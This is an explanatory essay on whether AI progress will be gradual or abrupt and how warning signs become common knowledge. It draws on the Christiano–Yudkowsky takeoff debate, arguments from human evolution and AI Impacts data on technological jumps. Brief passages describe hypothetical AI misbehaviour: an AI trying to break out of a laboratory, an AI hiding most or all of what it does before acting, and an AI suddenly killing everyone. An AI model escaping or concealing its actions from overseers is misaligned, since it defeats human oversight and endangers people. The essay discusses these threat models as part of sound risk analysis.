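# Gradual or abrupt progress in AI, and how warning signals shape public concern

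## The two questions and the terms they need

Debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on two questions. The first is whether the range of things AI systems can do grows steadily or in jumps. The second is what makes people treat a sign of danger as a reason to act. This second question includes whether early or vague announcements of general intelligence make later warnings easier to ignore, and what sort of evidence would justify a real alarm.

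Both questions matter to anyone who wants safeguards in place before AI systems can do serious harm. Safeguards take time to build, so the pace of progress limits what people can finish in time. Many safeguards, such as a law or an agreement among rival companies to slow down, also need a lot of people to act at about the same time, and those people have to recognise when to start.

### Capability, generality and AGI

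A system's capability is what it can do and how well it does it. Generality is the part of capability that concerns the range of tasks a single system can do or learn, regardless of how well it does each one. In 2024 Morris and colleagues proposed a scale that separates performance from generality. They define performance as the "depth" of a system's capabilities and generality as their "breadth", meaning the number of tasks on which the system reaches a chosen level, as quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). The scale sets performance levels by comparing systems with skilled adults. A "Competent" system matches the 50th percentile, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game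 Go, is classed as a narrow Virtuoso system.

Measuring generality by counting the tasks on which a system scores above a bar can make steady improvement look abrupt. For example, a system's scores on a hundred tasks might all rise by five points a year, with the bar at 50. If the scores start evenly spread between 0 and 50, about ten tasks clear the bar each year and generality seems to grow steadily. If they start bunched between 45 and 50, all hundred clear it within a year and generality seems to leap.

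Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. There is no agreed test for it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) collects and criticises several rival definitions, including one from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has spoken of a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". In 2023, Suleyman and Bhaskar set a much higher bar, requiring AGI to perform every human cognitive skill better than the smartest humans. Two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI, which is one reason there is no settled answer to whether AGI already exists.

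*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to specify a test for AGI. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It then uses a standard psychological theory of human abilities to divide cognition into ten domains worth 10% each, so that a score of 100% would be AGI. GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, scored 27%, and its 2025 successor GPT-5 scored 57%. Both models are now well out of date, but their scores show that the gains were uneven across domains. Mathematics rose from 4 points to the full 10 and on-the-spot reasoning from 0 to 7, while long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things, stayed at 0. Giving memory more weight would have produced a smaller overall gain from the same tests.

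Critics doubt that any such number can settle the matter. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" doesn't name a property, because nobody has agreed on which tasks to count, how to combine abilities, or how much time and computing power to allow. It adds that humans aren't general either, only good at the tasks their environment and culture require. *AI Must Embrace Specialization* agrees about humans and prefers to measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that whoever claims to have built AGI usually also chooses the tasks, and a result is only as general as those tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by specifying their tasks in advance. These objections seem to weaken claims that AGI arrived on a certain date more than they weaken the study of trends, since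 researchers can follow the same set of tests over time without deciding which score counts as AGI.

### Three meanings of "abrupt"

Much of the argument about pace uses the word "takeoff", meaning the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Barnett complained in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) that people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff turned out, when he asked, to mean quite different things. He found about a dozen senses in use. Most of the confusion that matters here comes from three possible meanings of "abrupt".

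One kind of abrupt progress is a discontinuity, a single step above the trend. Barnett takes his definition from the researcher Katja Grace, who measures the size of a step by the years of earlier progress it equals. If the best score on some test had been rising by 5 points a year and one new system raised it by 50, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. The trend might then continue at its old rate from the higher level.

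Another is a lasting change of pace. The score never leaps, but after some date it climbs by 10 points a year instead of 5. A well-known definition of takeoff by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, concerns this kind of change, measured in economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be far outside modern experience. It counts as slow because the world passes through this intermediate speed before output doubles in a year.

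A change of pace and a discontinuity can have different causes, and *Takeoff speeds and discontinuities* treats them as separate questions. The usual candidate for a change of pace is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. That loop could speed up progress sharply without causing a sudden jump, so gradual progress can also be fast. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that smooth progress may take less calendar time than a sudden jump would, because people start using each generation of AI early to help develop the next.

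Both senses depend on what counts as the earlier trend, which is a matter of judgement. Barnett notes that technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth. Someone extrapolating from the 1700s would have called the industrial revolution a break, but someone who looked further back and saw history as a series of ever faster periods of growth might not have.

In the remaining sense, a steady trend crosses a level that matters, and the consequences come all at once. For example, a capacity that doubles every year stands at about 3% of a threshold five years before reaching it, then at 6%, 12.5%, 25% and, one year before, 50%. Someone who saw at the 3% stage that the capacity had gained about one and a half percentage points over the past year, and assumed it would keep gaining at that rate, would expect it to take another 62 years to reach the threshold.

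Andy Jones, an AI researcher, gives a historical example in his essay *Horses* (2025). He says engines improved by about 20% a decade from 1700 onwards, but this made no difference to horses for more than a century. Then 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. At Jones's rate, engines would have improved by only 44% in those two decades. The example is loose because roads and fuel prices also affected whether farmers kept horses.

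His other example is chess, where progress is measured better. In the passage quoted in *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026), Jones says chess computers improved by 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which uses the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often each will win. He says a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later. These figures don't quite agree, because a 90% expected score corresponds to a lead of about 380 points, so the full reversal would take a swing of about 760 points, or fifteen years at that pace. Even so, anyone plotting the ratings could have foreseen computers overtaking grandmasters, though game results alone would have given little sign of it until shortly before it happened.

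### Evidence of danger and permission to act

People may believe a danger is real and still do nothing. Evidence changes what they believe about the danger, but getting them to act can also take a signal that changes what they expect of one another. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is based on this difference. He argues that a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave the building without looking foolish.

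The alarm adds common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) contrasts this with mutual knowledge, where each person knows a fact but may know nothing about what the others know. For example, every student in a class might know that the instructor will be late but believe that nobody else knows. Once one of them says it aloud, everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

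An announcement of this kind can change what people do even when it tells them nothing new. In one of the encyclopedia's puzzles, two diners at a barbecue have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, which both already know, and says he will ring a bell until every messy diner has wiped her face. Neither moves at the first ring. At the second, both reach for napkins, because each reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen that, concluded that she was the messy one, and reached for a napkin at the first ring. Without the announcement, neither could have reasoned this way.

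The effect also appears in experiments. Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) describes a study by Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and colleagues in which pairs of online players chose between working alone for a small, certain profit and working together for a larger one, which they got only if both chose it. About 15% of players tried to cooperate when they knew about the larger profit but not whether their partner knew. About 50% tried with shared knowledge, and 85% did when a loudspeaker announced the news to both players. The players had little money at stake and no reason to fear ridicule, so the study tells us more about coordination than about embarrassment.

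Many people can notice something without it becoming common knowledge. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) gives the example of residents who each watch an act of vandalism through a crack in their own curtains. They all know about it, but none can be sure that the others do. In the paper's first experiment, people who read about two characters witnessing an event together were 88% confident that the characters knew of the event, and 73% confident about beliefs nested six layers deep (she thinks that he thinks, and so on). When only one character knew about the other, confidence in the nested beliefs was far lower. Similarly, many people could read a worrying result in a technical report without any of them being sure that the others know about it.

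Pluralistic ignorance is worse than a lack of common knowledge because people are confidently wrong about each other. Each person hides a worry and takes the others' calm as evidence that all is well. Miller's *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) traces the idea to the psychologist Floyd Allport in the 1920s and gives the example of a lecture that confuses everybody. Every student stays quiet for fear of seeming stupid, and each takes the silence to mean that the others understood. It can also happen across a whole country. Sparkman and colleagues' *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022) found that 66% to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, while the average estimate of that support was 37% to 43%.

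### Fire alarms and warning shots

Writers on AI risk use two metaphors for events that might break this sort of silence. AISafety.info's *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an entry on a volunteer-run reference site, distinguishes them. A fire alarm occurs when AI reaches a level of capability that people already accept as a sign that AGI is near. A warning shot is an event in which an AI system does damage or misbehaves, for instance by trying to break out of a laboratory. The site's example of a fire alarm is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI has since reached that mark, but it would have worked as an alarm only if people had widely agreed beforehand on what it meant. There was no such agreement when AI passed older candidates, such as winning at chess and Go.

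Writers use these terms inconsistently. Some drop the social part of "fire alarm" and use it for any sign that AGI is close. Writers also disagree about how bad an event must be to count as a "warning shot". AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* gives a broad sense that covers any AI-caused event that raises concern, and a narrow one that requires something like mass death. The EA Forum's *Warning shot* entry uses the narrow sense and calls anything milder a "warning sign". A workable middle definition is an event in which an AI system does something harmful or alarming, short of catastrophe, that shows a danger is real.

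Even then, people have to agree that it showed this. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because one person may see a warning where another sees an easily patched bug. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* says an event would change minds only if it surprised people, they blamed AI for it, and it turned them against further development rather than towards more of it. A warning shot that met these conditions in full public view could also serve as a fire alarm, though one that met none of them would still be evidence for anyone who examined it.

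### How the two questions connect

The pace of progress affects how much time people have and whether anything happens that they would recognise as a warning. The table shows the combinations.

| | People recognise an alarm | People recognise no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual progress** | There is time to respond, and a shared moment at which to begin. | There is time to respond, but each advance looks much like the last and no moment stands out. |
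| **Abrupt progress** | The moment is clear, but little time may remain after it. | Little time remains, and people dispute or overlook the change while it happens. |

Writers who agree about one side of the table can differ about the other. In the scheme that Barnett summarises, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects that governments would have time to react to a takeoff lasting decades, but almost none if it lasted hours or days. More time does not by itself produce a warning. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the damage AI causes need not grow in proportion to its abilities, so a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. There might be no unmistakable sign of danger while systems are still weak enough to be safe. *Preparing for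 a Warning Shot* is more hopeful that a conspicuous failure could open discussion of restrictions that now look politically impossible.

A steady trend that crosses an important level belongs partly in both rows. It is gradual for the few people who follow the right measure, who may have years of notice, and abrupt for everyone else. For a while, then, the people who have time to act are not the ones who have seen a reason to.

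## Human evolution as an argument that generality arrives suddenly

The best-known argument for expecting a sudden jump in generality comes from biology. Humans and chimpanzees are closely related and have similar brains, yet humans have built nuclear reactors and landed on the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. Yudkowsky was already using this contrast in late 2008, when he and the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI on a blog. Their debate was later published as a book, and much of the subsequent argument about the pace of AI goes back to it.

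### The argument from chimpanzees

The argument starts with how little separates human brains from chimpanzee brains. Human brains are about four times as large, but Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms, meaning the way the brain processes information, rather than to size. There can't have been very many of these improvements, because natural selection adds genes slowly and each one has to help the animal that carries it.

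The gap in achievement is enormous by comparison, and most of it lies in fields that played no part in natural selection. In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky gives the example of a nuclear power plant. Building one takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and none of our distant ancestors had more children because they were good at metallurgy. Selection favoured people who could chip flint handaxes, make water pouches and outwit each other. The resulting brains were also good enough for nuclear engineering, once people had built up the necessary knowledge.

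Yudkowsky concludes that a fairly small change to a brain suited to a chimpanzee's life opened up a huge range of tasks at once. If such a change was possible in biology, a similar one may be possible in AI, and developers could come across it after years of building systems with only limited uses. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay that summarises the debate, adds that the step from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee also roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, without any dramatic result. By analogy, making AI models a hundred times larger might bring modest gains the first few times and then transform the world the next time.

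How sudden the human leap was depends on the timescale. About seven million years and many intermediate species separate humans from their last common ancestor with chimpanzees. *Homo erectus* probably had language but no mathematics, and it spread across most of the Old World without dominating it as modern humans do. The same essay compares those seven million years with the 500 million since the Cambrian period. If the longer span is scaled down to the history of AI research since 1955, the shorter one comes to about one year, though the essay admits the comparison is forced.

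Yudkowsky's own fossil evidence also suggests that the underlying ability improved steadily. He notes that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it took to get from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder than the last, the later step should have taken far longer.

Yudkowsky finds a second clue in brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so an animal that gained nothing from extra thinking would do better with a smaller brain. If more efficient algorithms had merely let our ancestors do the same thinking using less energy, their brains should have shrunk. They grew instead, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. Yudkowsky admits that little can be inferred from this about how large the returns were. Heads can't grow indefinitely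 without making childbirth more dangerous, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours.

This evidence fits a steady trend that crossed an important threshold at least as well as it fits a sudden jump in intelligence itself.

### Hanson's answer: content and culture

Hanson doubts that there is any single key to general ability. He thinks a system that can do many things holds many separate pieces of content, such as facts, skills and methods, each of which someone has to acquire or invent. A discovery gives an AI project one more useful piece, which other projects can copy or buy. On this view, progress resembles the Industrial Revolution, in which gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, with no identifiable day on which industrialisation happened.

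He also replies that the achievements cited in the comparison with chimpanzees come from culture rather than individual brains. No one could build a nuclear plant alone from scratch. People manage it because they talk, write and teach, so each generation starts with what earlier ones learned, and because there are far more people than chimpanzees. The crucial change in our ancestors may have been gaining the ability to pass knowledge on. AI developers already benefit from that ability, so it is not obvious that AI could get the same leap from it.

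Yudkowsky takes the cultural explanation seriously and accepts that whatever credit goes to writing or large populations can't also go to better brains. But he thinks these causes depend on each other. He argues that chimpanzees wired together to share skills directly would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years.

He also questions whether sharing knowledge was a gain that could happen only once. People share what they know slowly and imperfectly. AI systems might make thousands of copies of themselves and transfer complete skills, so humans may have barely begun to exploit what sharing knowledge makes possible. Someone who thinks the gain could happen only once can answer that going from no accumulated knowledge to a little matters far more than going from a little to a lot. Yudkowsky replies that the printing press only improved on writing, yet the gains that followed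 it seem to have been larger than those from writing or speech.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that human evolution is a poor guide to AI. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in general ability that outruns the methods for keeping AI safe.) The essay describes evolution as a slow outer process that adjusts how brains learn. Each brain starts from scratch, goes through billions of learning steps in one lifetime, and dies before evolution takes its next step, so most of what it learned is lost. Once culture allowed each generation to build on the last, a leap in human ability was bound to follow. Developers don't train AI in this wasteful way, so the essay argues that there is no reason to expect the same leap.

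*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out that a trait which sets modern humans apart need not have caused their success, which is a problem for any such explanation, including Yudkowsky's. Human children absorb far more from their elders than young chimpanzees do, but that capacity may have developed after the human leap had begun. The leap happened once, and its cause is still disputed. It seems fair to treat it as evidence that a small change can have very wide effects, but much less fair to use it to estimate the probability that AI will develop the same way.

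### Whether humans are more general at all

Some people reject a premise of the argument and say that humans are much more intelligent than other animals but hardly more general. On this view, someone with a doctorate is more intelligent than a child but no more general. A mouse can predict what it is about to sense, move in response and learn from its mistakes, and its brain is built much like a human brain, only smaller. Generality would then be very old, and mice and people would differ mostly in scale.

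This is partly a disagreement about words. If generality means the range of tasks a system can do or learn, humans have far more of it than chimpanzees, which can't learn algebra however long they have. Yudkowsky gives the number thirty-seven as an example of a concept that people can grasp but chimpanzees can't represent at all. He prefers to say that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees. He also thinks intelligence could be much more general than ours, because many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra.

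The view that animals are already general does not make gradual progress more likely. If a mouse lacks only scale, a developer who built an artificial mouse might reach human level and beyond by adding computing power. Today's language models wouldn't necessarily be on that path, since they learn mainly from human text and can't react to the physical world in real time as a mouse can.

### Christiano's answer: what evolution selected for

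Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, explains the chimpanzee gap differently. Selection among chimpanzees rewarded survival and reproduction in a chimpanzee's way of life, but did little to reward designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture. It may therefore have missed simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at all three. When our ancestors began to benefit from such abilities, the improvements came quickly because they were easy.

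*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* compares human evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. We shouldn't expect the same jump from a company that had always cared about sales. AI developers care a great deal about usefulness, and if an easy change would make their product ten times better, somebody will probably have made it already. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to improve fairly smoothly. He expects that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have changed the world a great deal.

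Readers of the essay raised the harder case of the mathematician John von Neumann, whose brain was about the same size as an average person's but who was vastly better at science. Christiano replied that his argument still applies but is weaker here, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky concedes that the growth of generality should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for it. His examples were MuZero, a program that learned many Atari games, and GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He thought both had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", because their abilities were broader than those of an animal at a similar stage but they understood less. But he denies that such systems must keep improving smoothly until they reach human level. Human evolution suggests to him that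 a deeper kind of ability exists, and developers might find it before the shallow kind has had much effect on the economy.

Yudkowsky also denies that a system with 95% of the technology should have even 10% of the impact. He asks which earlier cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He says AlphaGo contained little new technology but broke the trend in Go. These are real counterexamples to the idea that systems with nearly all of the technology always have large effects. But Yudkowsky chose them because they fit, and Christiano can answer with chess programs, ships and computers, which improved gradually. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts says it has seen no argument that justifies thinking a large jump is more likely for AGI than for technology in general, where such jumps are very rare.

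On the evidence available in 2021, the concession about shallow generality seems to favour Christiano, because aiming for generality had produced broad but weak systems first. It doesn't settle whether a deeper generality will come later. *Foom and doom 1* later restated the abrupt view for a kind of AI that doesn't yet exist, predicting that very little research will separate a version that looks irrelevant from one far beyond human ability. A commenter objected that Christiano expected weaker versions first for reasons that apply to any kind of AI, including this one.

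The two positions are closer than they may seem. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which examines Christiano's argument about selection, notes that even the continuous takeoff he expects would be much faster than any mainstream forecast. He also gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*.

### Christiano's test, with an example

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year doubling. He also expects output to double over eight years before it first doubles in two.

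Suppose that world output starts at 100 and grows along one of two invented paths.

| Year | Growth on path A | Output on path A | Growth on path B | Output on path B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| 1 | 5% | 105 | 5% | 105 |
| 2 | 10% | 116 | 5% | 110 |
| 3 | 20% | 139 | 5% | 116 |
| 4 | 30% | 180 | 5% | 122 |
| 5 | 50% | 270 | 10% | 134 |
| 6 | 100% | 541 | 100% | 267 |

On both paths, output first doubles within a year in year 6. Path A is a slow takeoff because output had already more than doubled over the four years from the end of year 1 to the end of year 5. Output on path B grew by only 27% over the same four years, so its takeoff is fast. Path B's output more than doubles between years 2 and 6, but that interval doesn't count because it includes the one-year doubling, and the four-year interval has to finish before the one-year interval starts. Without that condition,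 almost any takeoff would count as slow.

The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. Growth of 15% a year for a decade would be extraordinary, but it adds up to only 75% over four years. If output then doubled in a single year, the takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's test.

The historical record mostly fits the pattern he expects. AI Impacts looked for exceptions, periods in which world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and most likely another between 10,000 and 4000 BC. But estimates of output that far back are very rough, and a pattern in human economies may not hold for an economy run by AI.

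Yudkowsky objects that economic output is the wrong measure. He expects growth of about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Weaker systems might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but this would add little to output, because most of the delay comes from regulators. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing might do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide everything might act, so a small gain in ability could have a very large effect.

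Timing can also distort the result of Christiano's test. If AI gets from modest to superhuman ability in two or three years, the earlier systems won't have had time to spread through the economy, and the takeoff will count as fast even if ability rose smoothly. The test is therefore a better guide to how much warning the economy would give than to how capability changed. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, partly avoids this problem by asking how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. This measure depends on what AI could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use.

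### Recursive self-improvement

Even if generality grows smoothly, AI progress might still speed up sharply if AI can improve itself. The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that was better than people at every such activity could design a better machine, which could then design one better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't rely on evidence from human evolution, and it could apply even to a system with a narrow range of skills, provided that AI research was one of them.

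Whether self-improvement accelerates depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose an AI finds a 10% improvement to its own design. If each gain leads to another half as large, the gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on add up to about 20 percentage points, and progress slows toward a stop. If each gain leads to another 1.1 times as large, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, and they keep growing.

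Yudkowsky calls this multiplier *k*, the nuclear physics term for the average number of neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. He illustrates it with the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, where *k* was 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Enrico Fermi's team to watch the reaction and shut it down after 28 minutes. The reaction was slow because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that appeared after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

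The uranium example separates the size of the return from the time it takes to reinvest it, though Yudkowsky doesn't claim that AI must behave like uranium. Years would pass between improvements if an AI needed new chip factories for each one, but perhaps only hours if it could rewrite its own software or rent more computers.

He sets out three possibilities. If *k* is below 1, AI improves itself for a while and then stalls, perhaps because each further gain takes exponentially more computing power. If *k* is slightly above 1, growth speeds up but stays continuous, as the world economy's has. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson, on the grounds that any one AI would contribute only a tiny part of the world's research. That future would still be startling, since Hanson has predicted an economy that doubles in between a month and a year. If *k* is well above 1 and reinvestment is quick,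 the first system to start improving itself leaves all others behind.

Yudkowsky draws his reasons for expecting the last of these from human evolution. Natural selection applied a fairly steady pressure from outside and produced steady gains in intelligence. Humans have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so each gain would also increase the pressure for the next. In a comment on his 2008 debate post, he predicted that an intelligence explosion would come mostly from "brainware rewrites" and less from better hardware.

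He illustrates the point with Moore's law, the trend by which the density of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every year and a half. Researchers who thought a million times faster than people would get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. Their next generation of chips would presumably take less than a year and a half, but it would not arrive a million times sooner, because factories and experiments would not speed up with them. One of the main uncertainties is how much of AI research depends on steps like these.

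Christiano replies much as he did about chimpanzees. He argues that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, and will already have sped up research by then. Yudkowsky expects this middle stage to be short, because a system that makes slow but real progress on itself is already moving towards faster progress. Neither argument establishes how long the stage lasts, which depends on effects that researchers have only recently begun to measure.

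### The Olympiad forecasts

In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a disagreement they could settle within a few years. Yudkowsky named events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as a four-year doubling of the world economy and a $10 trillion training run, but none would help much in the short term. They eventually chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students in which about 8% of contestants win gold.

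Christiano recorded the forecasts in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in one of the years from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those contests. He had raised his odds of a gold after looking at old problems and medal cut-offs. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025.

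Christiano and Yudkowsky had described the event slightly differently. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explains that an AI that first solved the 2025 problems in December would have met Yudkowsky's wording but not his own. The difference didn't matter, because in July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that the contest's coordinators graded the answers. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, records that OpenAI had announced two days earlier that its model reached a gold-level result under the same rules as human contestants, with no tools or internet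 access. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but not by much. He had given an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so someone who trusted both men equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by at most two to one. If no AI had won gold, the same person would have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to one, because both men had expected that outcome. Christiano thought even these shifts might be too large, since neither of them had studied the question carefully.

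He had also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he thought it would be weak evidence about the deep nature of intelligence, or about whether progress is continuous in fields where many people are competing, because few had worked on proving theorems with AI. Yudkowsky was betting that a capability would arrive fairly soon, which could have happened through either smooth or abrupt progress.

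The details of the result don't show much about how it was reached. In 2024 DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, a silver-medal performance, but they took two to three days and needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language. The 2025 model made a considerable advance by working in ordinary language and within the time limit. Both companies' models solved five problems, just enough for gold, but Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. Neither model solved the remaining problem, which was much harder than anything AI had managed.

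## How often past technologies jumped

Yudkowsky cited Bitcoin and AlphaGo, while Christiano cited ships and chess programs. Counting jumps across many technologies is a fairer test than trading examples. The most thorough attempt is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

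Twenty of the 38 trends contained at least one jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress, and 15 contained at least one worth more than a hundred. There were 88 jumps in all, 39 of them worth more than a hundred years. Only 63 events caused these jumps, because one event can cause jumps in several trends.

Many of the 88 jumps are less impressive than they sound. When a trend is noisy or has few data points, the next point is hard to predict, so a departure from the prediction is not very surprising. A researcher therefore judged each jump and called it "robust" if it was a clear departure from the trend. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a robust jump of more than a hundred years.

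*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events that produced these jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German First World War gun that fired shells 25 miles into the air, the intercontinental missile, and a ceramic superconductor.

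### Measuring a jump in years

The size of a jump is

jump in years = (observed value − value predicted by the trend) ÷ the trend's yearly gain

Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, are a clear example of a jump. Researchers compete to find ones that work at higher temperatures. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives the record as 35 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1986 and 93 in 1987. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and at that rate it would have reached 35.41 in 1987. The extra 57.59 kelvin equals about 140 years of progress at the earlier rate.

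Another material reached 105 kelvin later in 1987. At the old rate, the extra 12 kelvin would have been a 29-year jump. AI Impacts scored it as a 10-year jump, which means it was already measuring against a steeper trend. Researchers have to choose which trend to compare each data point with. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers treated a trend as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and usually recognised a new, faster trend only after two surprising points in a row.

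The measured size of a jump can depend heavily on the curve used for the past trend. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and Grace puts it roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that pointed to ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. The steeper curve fitted the past better but would have forecast badly, since nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

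The choice of metric matters just as much. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was a 2,085-year jump in the speed of a short message. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

### Where the jumps came from

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by what they measure. "Product features" are qualities of a usable product that aren't its main purpose, such as a ship's size. "Technical features" are basic physical quantities, such as the brightness of a light source. "Product performance" is a measure close to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day.

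| Kind of metric | Trends examined | With a jump over 10 years | With a jump over 100 years | Jumps in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 | 11 | 73 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Product features account for 73 of the 88 jumps. Six performance trends are too few to prove much, but the difference has a plausible explanation. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. Gunmakers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but buyers would get little more for their money than before. The group offers this as a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well history supports it.

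Some jumps happened when a steadily improving technology first became able to do the task being measured. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships. No aeroplane crossed without stopping until 1919, and by then aeroplanes were much faster. AI Impacts estimates that the 1919 flight, at 106 knots, was 351 years ahead of the trend. Anyone following the range and speed of aircraft separately could have seen the jump coming.

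Missiles are a similar case. Grace points out that a ballistic missile, which coasts for most of its flight, has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all. Once rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, it was predictable that the speed of delivering a weapon across the ocean would jump.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a technological jump, and they were one when measured by explosive power per unit of weight. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half the power of TNT to about twice its power. In 1945, the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

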